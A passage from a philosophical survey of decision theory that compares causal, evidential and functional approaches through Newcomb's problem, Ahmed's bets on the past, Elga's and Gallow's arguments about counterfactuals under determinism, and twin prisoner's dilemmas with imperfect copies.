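P(choice, prediction) = P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)

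P(choice, prediction) = P(choice | prediction) × P(prediction)

Fearful uses the first equation. He thinks the predictor controls how well her prediction matches his choice, and that he controls only the probability of each choice, so his best strategy is to take one box with certainty. Realist uses the second equation. He thinks the predictor controls only the probability of each prediction, and that he can choose with whatever probabilities he likes regardless of what she predicted, so his best strategy is to take both boxes.

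Each view is consistent, but nobody can hold both. Suppose the agent tosses two coins and takes both boxes unless both land heads. He will take both boxes 75% of the time, whatever the predictor expected. The predictor can then be right at most 75% of the time, by always predicting two boxes, so she no longer controls her own accuracy. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two views conflict whenever the predictor's accuracy is above one half and the same for both choices, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. They therefore regard the assumption that the predictor is perfect as a distraction.

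Wolpert and Benford show the difference by reversing the order of events. Suppose the predictor makes her "prediction" after the choice, perhaps even by watching it. Fearful now thinks the predictor can see him, while Realist thinks he can hide his choice from her completely. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question "is not properly posed", and that it has a unique correct answer once we say which game the agent is playing.

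Wolpert and Benford's framework describes some two-boxers well. People who say that they are free to surprise the predictor seem to be playing Realist's game. But the framework does not describe Lewis, who would defect even against a perfect twin. He accepts the correlation but thinks it gives him no reason to cooperate. According to Wolpert and Benford, anyone who accepts the correlation is playing Fearful's game and ought to take one box. They regard it as an advantage that they never mention causation, but Lewis's argument is about causation. Price (2011) instead says that two-boxers give priority to their causal beliefs and one-boxers to their evidential ones. On that description, the two sides could share all their beliefs of both kinds and still disagree.

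### Whether the act is an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour offer a diagnosis that takes causation into account. They distinguish an event from an action that brings it about. In the barometer example, the event is the needle's fall and the action is the finger's push. Someone who conditions on the push, using only ordinary conditional probability, will get the same answer as someone who uses Pearl's "do" operator.

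They apply this to decisions as follows:

1. Both parties maximise conditional expected utility, as EDT prescribes.
2. An intervention is a cause of the act that comes from outside the rest of the causal graph. It sets the act without being influenced by the agent's disposition.
3. In a causal graph that includes all the common causes, a variable gives no information about anything it does not cause, once we know its own direct causes. This assumption is called the causal Markov condition.
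4. An intervention has no causes in the graph, and it does not cause the prediction. So it gives no information about the prediction.
5. If the agent's options are interventions, the probability p that box B is full is the same for both, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. If her options are ordinary acts, they are evidence of her disposition, and taking one box is worth $990,000 against $11,000.

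A causal theorist and an evidential theorist could use the same formula and disagree only about what happens when someone decides. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes Meek and Glymour as saying that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Meek and Glymour think the causal theorist believes an intervention occurs and the evidential theorist does not, but Stern notes that they take no stand on which belief is right.

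If the dispute is about a fact, an agent can be uncertain about that fact. Let r be her credence (degree of belief) that her act is an intervention, and suppose r is the same whichever act she considers. If her act is not an intervention, the 99% correlation holds.

- One box: r × p × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $990,000
- Two boxes: r × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − r) × $11,000

The terms containing p cancel when we compare the two choices. One-boxing is better if (1 − r) × $979,000 is greater than r × $1,000, which holds when r is below about 0.999. An agent who is 99% sure that she is intervening should still take one box, because doing so is worth $8,800 more in expectation.

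It is hard to see how the agent could be as sure that her choice is an intervention as two-boxing requires. Suppose the predictor is right about interventions only half the time, no better than guessing, and never errs about any other choice. To be right 99% of the time overall, the predictor can face interventions in at most 2% of cases. Unless the agent has some reason to think she is unlike the other people the predictor has studied, r, her probability that she is intervening, should be small.

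In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how a two-boxer could agree that she is probably not intervening, but reply that if she isn't, she is not making a genuine choice. She could then argue that because norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, she should ignore the possibility that she is not intervening and choose as if r were 1. According to Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, came to a related view late in life. He stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's impossible staircase.

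Given this reply, the one-boxer and the two-boxer no longer disagree about what happens in the story, and they may assign the same small value to r. They disagree about what counts as choosing, and so about which possibilities the agent should consider when she deliberates. Their dispute is closer to one about what an agent is than to one about how a predictor works.

### Where the shared formula fails

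In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz doubts that agents always have interventions available. An agent's disposition might completely determine her choice, and the predictor might make mistakes because he sees only part of that disposition. Nothing would then break the link between disposition and act, so there would be no intervention to condition on. But the agent would still have to decide what to do, just as a robot with a deterministic program does. Schwarz adds that something other than the agent could break the link. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles might sometimes move her hand to one box. These are technically interventions, but it would be odd to evaluate her options by asking what such a twitch would bring her.

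In a later post, Schwarz adds that an agent in Newcomb's problem can hardly regard her decision as an independent disturbance, since she should be confident that the predictor foresaw it.

Even when everyone agrees that the act is an intervention, the evidential formula can give a verdict that no causal theorist would accept. Schwarz develops an example of this from an observation of Stern's. An agent is considering whether to smoke, which she knows has no effect on her health. She divides her belief equally between two hypotheses about the objective chances. On one, there is a 90% chance that she will intervene to smoke and a 90% chance that she will stay healthy. On the other, both chances are 10%. Each hypothesis treats smoking and health as independent. But if she intervenes to smoke, that is evidence for the hypothesis that made it likely, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9:

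- P(healthy | intervenes to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- P(healthy | intervenes to abstain) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If she conditions on her intervention, she will smoke for the sake of her health. The causal Markov condition does not prevent this, because it applies to the objective chances and she is uncertain what they are.

Stern gives another counterexample in which the agent has evidence about an effect of her act. A pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could be responsible, and underweight babies are more likely to survive if smoking is the cause. Taking up smoking would make the genetic condition less probable, since it would provide another explanation of the low weight. So the evidential formula recommends smoking, even though smoking would not remove the condition. She and a causal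 theorist may agree on the entire graph and on the fact that she is intervening, but still disagree about whether she should smoke.

One way to repair the formula is to hold the agent's credences in the causal hypotheses fixed while she compares her options. She works out the value of each act separately on each hypothesis K, and weights the results by how probable she thought K was to begin with:

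EU(a) = Σ P(K) × EU(a, given K)

In Schwarz's smoking example, the probability of staying healthy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not the agent smokes. Schwarz notes that this way of calculating is more or less the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s. If "box B is full" and "box B is empty" are among the hypotheses, the theory recommends taking both boxes, with no need for interventions. But someone who adopts it no longer uses the formula she was supposed to share with the evidentialist.

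Stern offers a repair that keeps the evidential formula. He suggests that just before someone makes a genuine choice, each option has the same chance of being chosen. If so, neither hypothesis in the smoking example could be true, and an agent would learn nothing about the chances from her choice. He finds the view attractive because it would solve these problems together, but leaves open whether to accept it. It is a strong claim about people whose upbringing and character incline them towards some options over others.

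### A decision that came before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He reaches this conclusion by changing the causal graph of Newcomb's problem. He still denies that evidence alone should guide a choice, and recommends smoking to someone whose gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual explanation of why causal agents end up poorer, which is that the predictor rewards irrationality, but this later came to sound self-pitying to him.

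He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 to form the intention, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She gets the money if a brain scan finds the intention, whether or not she later drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot intend to drink it.

Spohn replies that we should distinguish an act from the decision that causes it, and ask when she decides. If she decides only at noon, her decision comes too late to affect the scan. But the scientist asked her to make up her mind before midnight, which includes intending not to reconsider. That earlier decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, she should decide to drink, and the next day she should drink without reconsidering.

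For Newcomb's problem, he compares his own graph with one from the philosopher Ellery Eells:

- Eells: earlier cause → decision → act, and earlier cause → prediction
- Spohn: decision → act, and decision → prediction

In Eells's graph, a common cause, such as the agent's character, influences both her decision and the prediction. If she knows what she believes and wants, and so how she is deciding, she learns nothing more about her character from the act itself, so she should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision causes the prediction. If the predictor detects decisions with 99% accuracy, deciding to take one box is worth $990,000 and deciding to take both is worth $11,000. Evidentialists calculate the same figures, but in Spohn's graph they measure the effects of the decision.

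If we delete the decision from Spohn's graph, the act and the prediction remain correlated, but nothing in the graph explains the correlation. Spohn therefore draws a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction. The arrow means that the graph leaves out a common cause of the two, not that the act affects the past. He explains the difference with another version of the smoking case, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. He says a rational person in that case would avoid having the desire and would not smoke.

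Unlike the person in the toxin puzzle, someone facing Newcomb's boxes may never have heard of the problem, so she seems to decide on the spot, long after the prediction. Spohn replies to this difficulty that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment when she deliberates. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people held before anybody asked them. He admits that it sounds strange to have decided a question without ever considering it, and that this may be the weak part of his account, but he insists it is the only weak part.

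A two-boxer can object that people change their minds about Newcomb's problem after reading an argument. If deliberation can change the agent's decision, the predictor must have responded to something earlier than the decision, as in Eells's graph. If deliberation can only reveal an existing commitment, it is unclear how advice to take one box helps an agent who discovers that she was committed to taking two. Spohn can reply that she was irrational all along. But he also says that the predictor expects one-boxing because she has observed the agent's consistent rationality. The predictor could infer one-boxing from rationality only if rational people take one box, which Spohn's opponents deny.

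*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing but does so differently, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

Spohn's argument for one-boxing does not require the algorithmic ontology, because his agent is one physical thing whose decision has two effects. If we apply his graph to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each twin's decision causes her own act but not the other twin's decision, and their shared source code causes both decisions. Eells's graph has the same structure, so a causal agent who takes one box for Spohn's reason could still defect against her twin.

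### Points of intervention

Lewis asks what would happen if the agent acted differently, while Spohn asks what would happen if she had decided differently. We can classify decision theories by where in the causal chain the agent imagines a change. The forum post *Decision theory* describes an agent who imagines the change at the node for her action and keeps the probabilities of the other nodes fixed, so she takes both boxes.

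We can classify the problems in a similar way, by where the correlation comes from. Suppose the agent's character causes her decision and her decision causes her act. A predictor might have studied her character, scanned her brain for the decision, or cheated by watching her hand. If the predictor is reliable, the verdicts are:

| The agent imagines a change in | Predictor studied her character | Predictor scanned her decision | Predictor watches her hand |
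|---|---|---|---|
| **Her character** | One box | One box | One box |
| **Her decision** | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| **Her act** | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

The agent takes one box if the predictor observes the thing she imagines changing, or one of its effects. Two people who disagree because they are in different columns have imagined different stories, and they can settle it by agreeing on how the predictor works. Two people in the same column but different rows already agree on how the predictor works but disagree about what varies with the choice, which is a disagreement about ontology in the sense used here.

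Yudkowsky and Soares add another row, in which the agent imagines a change in the output of her decision function. If the predictor's method amounts to running the same function, the answer in every column of this row is to take one box. This is also the only row in which the imagined change affects the choice of the twin in the other room.

Someone may also think that more than one row matters. She may hold that taking both boxes is the best act and that a one-boxer's character is the best one to have. When the two conflict, she would see no single answer to what is rational. A one-boxer might be right about character and a two-boxer about acts, and it would be a mistake to assume that they were evaluating the same thing.

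### A fully specified case

We can now add details to the story that answer these questions about its causes. Yesterday a scanner recorded the agent's disposition, which determines her choice, including any change of mind. She will not know what the disposition was until she has chosen. The scanner misreads 1% of dispositions of each kind. A machine set the contents of box B according to the scanner's reading and sealed it, and nothing the agent does now can affect those contents.

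The prediction is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, which answers Levi's question. There is no trick and no influence on the past, which answers Mackie's. The prediction depends on something earlier than the decision, so Eells's graph applies rather than Spohn's. Nothing interferes with the link between the disposition and the act, so there is no intervention in Meek and Glymour's technical sense, and r is zero.

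Ben, the evidentialist, takes one box. If Meek and Glymour were right about the whole dispute, a causal theorist who accepted this description would do the same. But someone who reasons as Lewis does still takes both, because the box is sealed and box A contains $1,000. This two-boxer might reply that the agent makes no genuine choice here, but then he would have no advice for her, and two-boxers usually do advise people in her position. It seems more natural to say that he and Ben agree about the causes and correlations but rank the options by different rules.

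The extra detail does not resolve the disagreement between Anna and Lewis either. They could not determine from another scanner or a better description of the machines whether to draw an arrow from one twin's policy to the other's.

The details do settle some other disputes. The two evidentialists who understood the predictor's record differently should now agree, and so should two causal theorists if one of them had suspected a conjuror. Spohn would lose his reason for taking one box if he accepted that the predictor had responded to something earlier than the decision.

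But the scanner story also gives the parties something new to disagree about. If the agent's disposition determines her choice, they can imagine her choosing otherwise only by imagining either that her disposition was different yesterday or that a law of nature failed today.

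## Checking what is held fixed: the past or the laws of nature

Suppose a causal theorist asks what the agent in the scanner story would have found if she had made the other choice. Neither the causal rule nor the physical ontology determines whether he should imagine a different disposition or a broken law. He needs a further view about what would have been true if she had acted otherwise.

If determinism is true, the same difficulty affects every choice. Determinism is the view that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens at every other time. Usually it makes no practical difference whether we hold the past or the laws fixed. Someone who wonders whether to leave her umbrella at home can hold the past fixed and imagine that one neuron fired against the laws, or hold the laws fixed and imagine that some particles started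 out in slightly different places long ago. Either way, she gets wet. But in some bets, which option looks best depends on which of the two she holds fixed.

### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, describes such a bet. Billy tells Suzie that he has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it. She must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
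|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Gain $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | Gain $1 | Lose $10 |

P is true if and only if the state of the world yesterday causes Suzie to choose Bet 2 today. Suzie believes Billy. She also believes that determinism is true and that she is nevertheless free to take either bet.

A causal agent who thinks she cannot affect yesterday's world assigns P the same probability p whichever bet she considers:

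- Bet 1: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = p × $11 − $1
- Bet 2: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = p × $11 − $10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever p is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the state of the world yesterday caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. An evidential agent conditions on each act, and so takes Bet 2.

Ahmed argues from this as follows:

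1. If CDT is true, it gives Suzie correct advice, because she is free in the sense that there is some point in her deliberating.
2. CDT advises her to take Bet 1.
3. The correct advice is to take Bet 2, since she is certain to win it and certain to lose the other.
4. So CDT is false.

The second step needs a theory of counterfactuals, and Ahmed takes one from Lewis. We evaluate "if Nixon had pressed the button on his washing machine, his clothes would be ready" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which he presses it. On Lewis's account, history in those worlds matches ours until just before the press. Then a small miracle occurs, a violation of our actual laws. Perhaps a neuron fires that didn't actually fire. Events afterwards follow the laws again. P concerns the past, so it has the same truth value whichever bet Suzie imagines taking. Ahmed chose one formulation of CDT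 for simplicity, but he thinks any theory that deserves to be called causal must agree about Suzie.

He concludes that the causal rule is at fault. In his later book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he recommends that a deliberating agent think of herself as choosing between whole histories, which differ in their pasts as well as their futures. The past differences are usually microscopic and matter to nobody, but they matter to Suzie because she has bet on them.

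### How the bet is worded

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, finds two faults in the story as Billy tells it. First, if yesterday's world caused Suzie to take Bet 2, then she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. P is therefore within her control, and a causal agent should take Bet 2 after all. Second, if Billy finds out who has won by simply looking at which bet she took, the payoff depends on her act and not on the past, and CDT again recommends Bet 2.

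In Ahmed's more careful version, Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. If P is true, it would still have been true even if a miracle had made her raise her hand. To avoid the problem about settling the bet, Ahmed suggests an agent who simply prefers that the past had been a certain way.

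Schwarz thinks the reference to the actual world causes more trouble. He compares it to a bet that everything is just as it actually is. On one reading, the bet cannot lose. On another, the proposition picks out this world in all its detail, so it would have been false if the agent had done anything differently. An agent who expects to bet on the proposition could then calculate that she would have won by betting against it. Schwarz would prefer to name a specific system of laws and spell out P as a list of possible past states.

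On the repaired version, his intuition is weak but opposed to Ahmed's. The case looks to him like Newcomb's problem because the ancient state is in effect a prediction of what Suzie will do, so he thinks she should take the option that is better either way. Ahmed's third step would not persuade a committed two-boxer, who has already accepted that the better act can go with the worse result. In Suzie's case the worse result is certain, which may make her loss harder to accept than a two-boxer's.

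### The same rule with different counterfactuals

Even if we share Ahmed's intuition that Suzie should take Bet 2, we need not give up the causal rule. As Schwarz explains, Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that in a deterministic world, if anyone had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been different. On this view, if Suzie took Bet 1, P would be false and she would lose $1. If she took Bet 2, P would be true and she would gain $1, so she should take Bet 2. Spohn reached one-boxing by revising the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Dorr's argument requires no such revision, and he does not claim that Suzie causes the distant past.

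Ahmed replies that a theory using such a non-causal dependence should not be called causal. Schwarz thinks the name matters less, but he has a related worry. If Suzie takes Bet 2, nothing she does brings about the past she hoped for, so it is unclear why that past should count in favour of her act.

Holding the laws fixed also leads to a bad verdict. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023), shows this with two cases adapted from Ahmed. ("Backtracking" here means supposing that, had the present been different, the past would have been different too.) In each case, an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic chooses between bets a and b. Bet a pays $10 if a given proposition is true and nothing if it is false, while bet b pays $1 if it is true and $11 if it is false. In the miracle bet, the proposition is that no miracle ever occurs. In the bet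 on the initial conditions, it is that the universe began in a state c. She is certain of the proposition in both cases, so it seems obvious that she should take a each time.

Suppose she follows Lewis and holds the past fixed in the miracle bet. If she takes a, she wins $10, but if she had taken b, there would have been a miracle and she would have won $11. If she takes b, she wins $1, but if she had taken a, there would have been a miracle and she would have won nothing. Either way, b is $1 better. If she holds the laws fixed instead, the same reasoning leads her to take b in the bet on the initial conditions.

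| A causal agent who holds fixed | Suzie's bet | Miracle bet | Bet on the initial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The past** | Bet 1 | Bet b | Bet a |
| **The laws** | Bet 2 | Bet a | Bet b |

Every entry comes from the same decision rule and the same physical ontology. We cannot blame the rule alone for the bad verdicts, because we can remove any one of them by changing the counterfactuals. But someone who adopts Dorr's view to avoid the bad verdict in Suzie's case has to bet that the universe did not begin the way she is certain it did. Dorr's defenders can say that anyone who cares about how the universe began has very odd interests, so our intuitions about her may not be reliable.

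### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory can avoid both kinds of bad verdict if it equates the value of an act with its expected value on the supposition that one performs it. Such theories include CDT and EDT in their usual forms, so they cannot avoid both kinds of verdict by adopting a more ingenious account of counterfactuals.

Elga's proof uses two decisions. D is a deterministic theory of the laws, which the agent thinks more likely true than false. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand.

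- **Betting on the laws.** She raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. She wants only to endorse what is true and deny what is false. It seems she should raise it.
- **Newcomb on the past.** She very much wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. We can give H the value of the million and keeping her hand down the value of the thousand. She can't affect H, so two-boxers should tell her to keep her hand down.

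Suppose a theory gives both verdicts, however small the second preference is compared with the first. Then:

1. If D is true and she raises her hand, H is true. So on the supposition that she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
2. To keep her hand down for the sake of even a tiny benefit, she must think H at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it.
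3. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand. So on the supposition that she keeps it down, D is false whenever H is true, and "D is false" is at least as probable as H.
4. It follows that "D is false", supposing that she keeps it down, is at least as probable as D, supposing that she raises it.
5. But to prefer endorsing D, she must think D more probable on the supposition that she endorses it than "D is false" is on the supposition that she denies it. That contradicts step 4.

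Suppose she keeps the probability of D at 0.9 whichever act she considers. She then endorses D in the first decision. In the second decision, H has a probability of at least 0.9 if she raises her hand and at most 0.1 if she does not. Raising it is therefore worth at least $900,000, and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000, so she raises it, which amounts to taking one box.

Elga describes himself as a causal decision theorist and doesn't say which assumption he would abandon. An evidentialist can reject the two-boxing verdict without regret. A causal theorist who thinks laws merely summarize what happens might say that her choice influences what the laws are. She could also adopt a theory outside the family Elga considers, such as one that holds the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. Elga replies that it is hard to say in general which to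 hold fixed, especially in a decision that combines the two bets. In the forthcoming paper *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara takes up this approach and develops a version of CDT that allows for how counterfactuals depend on context.

### Denying that the dominance argument applies

Elga and Schwarz both discuss a response that James Joyce made in 2016 in a review of Ahmed's book. It concerns what may count as a column in a decision table. In outline, applied to Suzie, it runs:

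1. The dominance argument compares two acts within each possible state of the world. A state belongs in the table only if it would still have obtained whichever act the agent performed.
2. Whether Suzie's acts are possible depends on both the past and the laws, so the states should specify both.
3. One state is that P is true and the deterministic laws hold. In that state she cannot take Bet 1. Had she taken it, either the past or the laws would have been different, so the state would not have obtained.
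4. This division into states therefore does not meet the requirement in step 1, and Suzie's problem is not a genuine Newcomb problem.

If Joyce is right, Billy's table is misleading. Its column for "P is true" shows that Suzie would gain $10 by taking Bet 1, but that payoff is available only if the laws fail.

Joyce considers only one way of dividing up the states. Elga uses his two decisions to extend the argument to others. If the agent cannot affect H or D, the probability she gives to each should not depend on which act she supposes. But H is at least as probable as D on the supposition that she raises her hand, and no more probable than "D is false" on the supposition that she does not. If the probabilities of H and D are the same under both suppositions, these conditions can both hold only if D has a probability of at most one half, and she thinks D is more likely than not.

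A causal theorist who says that these cases are not real decisions must explain why ordinary cases are. Under determinism, a full account of the past and the laws rules out all but one act in every choice anyone makes. She can answer that ordinary decisions do not need such detailed states. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella need only distinguish rain from no rain, and either act is compatible with both. This reply seems fair for Suzie's bet, but less so for the bet on the laws. Somebody who has good evidence for a theory and has to say whether it is true appears to face a decision, and an easy one. Schwarz regards the bet on the laws as the serious challenge to CDT, but he is tempted to say that there is no fact about what to do in either case, because the supposition that CDT requires may be undefined there.

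### Gallow's proposal

Gallow thinks that both bets in his pair are real decisions and that a causal agent should take bet a in each. He begins with four claims about someone who in fact takes a:

1. If she had not taken a, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If she had not taken a, the initial conditions would not have been different.
3. If she had not taken a, something that is actually true would have been false.
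4. If two things would have been so, then anything they jointly guarantee would have been so too.

In a deterministic world without miracles, the initial conditions guarantee everything that happens. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that everything would have been exactly as it is, which contradicts the third. Lewis rejects the first claim, Dorr the second and Gallow the fourth.

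He evaluates a counterfactual by intervening on the act in a causal model and keeping everything that is not downstream of the act at its actual value. The model of the miracle bet has three variables: which bet she takes, whether a miracle occurs, and how much she wins. The bet does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so we change her bet from a to b, keep "no miracle", and find that she would have won $1 instead of $10. A second model gives the same result for the initial conditions.

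Gallow counts a model as correct only if every combination of its variables' values is possible. Without this requirement, a model in which playing poker causes people to play cards could count as correct. So no correct model can contain the bet, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because she cannot take b if the initial conditions are the actual ones and no miracle occurs. We can say that if she had taken b, there would have been no miracle, and we can say separately that the universe would have begun in the same way, but the theory doesn't settle whether both would have been true.

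Gallow must also show that the act does not influence whether there is a miracle. On Lewis's account, all the nearby worlds in which the agent takes *b* contain one. Gallow points out that she could have taken *a* in slightly different ways, and that on Lewis's account those worlds contain miracles too. The actual world contains none, so she can take *a* with or without a miracle, and taking *a* does not determine whether one occurs. This argument works only if the worlds in which she takes *a* in a slightly different way count as "not too different" from the actual one.

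In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), Schwarz objects that the actual world is surely more like itself than any other world is, so Gallow's notion of closeness must be a technical one, and he sees little independent reason to define it this way. He also constructs a case in which Gallow's published conditions imply that if someone had bet that a past event never happened, the event would never have happened. Gallow replied in the comments that the fault came from simplifying his theory, and that his 2016 work excludes the case by requiring the model to remain correct in certain counterfactual worlds. Schwarz finds this requirement strange, because a world with a miracle might well have a different causal structure from ours.

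The most important objection concerns the two models that Gallow cannot combine. Schwarz would expect two correct partial models of one world to fit into a larger one. He draws out the consequence with bets. Suppose one deal pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs $1 if there is, and another does the same for the initial conditions. Gallow recommends accepting each. But he has no verdict on a single deal that pays the sum of the two, although it seems to be the same pair of deals on one piece of paper. (Schwarz's own figures for the single deal do not quite add up to the separate ones, but this does not affect the objection.)

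Gallow admits that his theory gives no clear answer when a bet depends on both conditions, and he thinks intuition gives none either. He supports this with the example of a coin that someone could flip but doesn't. She can't control whether it fails to land heads, or whether it fails to land tails. But she can control whether it lands neither way, because it will land heads or tails if she flips it. So two facts may each be outside her control while their combination is not. In reply to Schwarz, he adds that she might reasonably flip the coin in order to bet that it won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will land neither way.

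This shows that control over a combination can differ from control over its parts. It does not fully answer Schwarz, because his deal pays a sum and does not require both conditions to hold. If someone makes both coin bets on one flip, exactly one of them pays, and the pair is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately. We also probably do have an intuition about the combined case. In an earlier post, *Two Puzzles About Truthfulness*, Schwarz imagines someone with strong evidence both for a system of deterministic laws and for the universe's exact initial state. He thinks that, intuitively, she should say yes if asked whether both are true.

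### Consequences for other decisions

Ahmed keeps the usual counterfactuals and counts the bad verdict on bets of this kind against the causal rule, while Gallow counts it against the counterfactuals. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Williamson and Sandgren side with Gallow on this point and blame the standard method for assessing counterfactuals. Kment, in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, revises the rule but keeps it causal. On his version, the agent evaluates each option assuming that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. Suzie therefore assumes that P is false when she evaluates Bet 1 and true when she evaluates Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2.

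To choose between these diagnoses, we have to look at what they imply in other cases. Someone who accepts EDT because of Ahmed's argument must also take only one box in Newcomb's problem, even though the money is already sealed inside, and cooperate with a twin she cannot affect. If she finds those verdicts as bad as Suzie's certain loss, Suzie's case gives her no reason to switch to EDT.

As one repair, Williamson and Sandgren suggest adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals, as Schwarz had in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). A causal agent could then hold both the past and the laws fixed while imagining acting otherwise, even though no possible world allows this. She would have to explain which claims are true in an impossible situation. Defenders of FDT face a similar task when they suppose that a fixed computation has a different output. A causal theorist who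 accepts this repair can therefore no longer object to FDT merely because it relies on impossible suppositions.

A causal theorist who holds the laws fixed has to accept that if the agent had taken one box, her disposition yesterday would have been different. If the difference would have been large enough for the scanner to detect, box B would probably have contained the million, and she should take one box. She can still take both if she thinks the difference would have been microscopic and the scanner would have given the same reading, which would then have been one of its rare mistakes.

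The twins' case depends on a similar detail. Suppose the twins are programs, and one is a causal agent who regards herself as one physical thing. To imagine cooperating without any breach of the laws of nature, she must imagine that something earlier was different. If she imagines a fault in her own machine, her twin still defects and she gains nothing by cooperating. If she imagines that the twins' source code was different, both programs cooperate, and she has a reason to cooperate without thinking that she is an algorithm.

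## Choosing cases that tell the components apart

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Lewis now agree on how everything in the story works and on what to hold fixed when they imagine acting otherwise. Anna and Ben still cooperate with an exact twin, and Lewis still defects. Anna thinks she is choosing for both prisoners, while Ben thinks he is choosing only for himself, but we can't tell this from their answers. If we change only one feature of the case, though, one of the three may change their answer while the others do not.

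A doctor looking for a food allergy works in much the same way. She removes one food at a time from the patient's diet, because if she removed milk and eggs together and the rash cleared, she wouldn't know which food had caused it.

### A twin who is not an exact copy

An obvious feature to change is how alike the prisoners are. Let q be the probability that the other prisoner makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With the same payoffs as before, an evidential agent compares:

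- Cooperate: q × $1,000,000
- Defect: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better when q × $2,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, which means q must be above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. If q is 0.9, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000, so Ben cooperates. Lewis defects at every value of q, since defecting brings him $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does. Lowering q from 1 to 0.9 therefore changes neither man's choice.

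Anna's verdict depends on why the match is imperfect. Two opponents, a noisy twin and a cousin, could each match her nine times in ten. The noisy twin runs her program on a machine that reverses the output one time in ten. The cousin runs a different program that somebody else wrote from the same textbook. It agrees with hers in nine out of ten dilemmas of this kind.

Anna's figures against the noisy twin are the same as Ben's. If her program yields "cooperate", so does the twin's, and the twin's machine carries out that output correctly with probability 0.9. Yudkowsky and Soares treat imperfect copies the same way in their example of two calculators. The chance that a cosmic ray strikes one calculator and changes its display weakens the dependence between the two outputs but does not remove it.

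When Anna plays against the cousin, it matters how strict her ontology is. On a strict algorithmic ontology, only something that runs the same computation is an instance of the agent, and the cousin runs a different one. If Anna's program had produced a different output, the cousin's output would not have changed. The probability that the cousin cooperates is therefore the same whichever output Anna supposes for her own program, so she defects because defecting is worth $1,000 more.

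So if we keep q at 0.9 and replace the noisy twin with the cousin, Anna changes her answer but Ben and Lewis do not. The cousin case therefore separates Anna from Ben, which the exact twin case could not do.

### Kollin's argument that real opponents are cousins

Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that almost any opponent a functional agent really meets will be more like the cousin than the noisy twin. The argument compares two versions of the theory, one that intervenes on the output of the agent's algorithm and one that conditions on it:

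1. No real agent carries out an ideal decision theory. Agents approximate it, for example by estimating expected utilities from random samples, or by using rules of thumb where planning is too hard.
2. Two agents will approximate the theory differently, if only because one has more computing power.
3. A decision algorithm corresponds to the whole list of acts that it yields in all possible situations. If two lists differ anywhere, the algorithms are different, and each needs its own node in the causal graph. Both nodes lie downstream of the ideal theory.
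4. Intervening on one of these nodes leaves the other unchanged. Defecting therefore dominates, and the causal version recommends it.
5. Each agent's output is still evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and so of what the other agent will do. If the two are similar enough, the evidential version recommends cooperating.

Kollin compares this with a physical ontology on which any exact duplicate of me is me, so that I control what it does. A causal agent who accepted that ontology could cooperate with her duplicate. But if someone painted one of the two rooms a different colour, the prisoners would no longer be exact duplicates, and she would defect.

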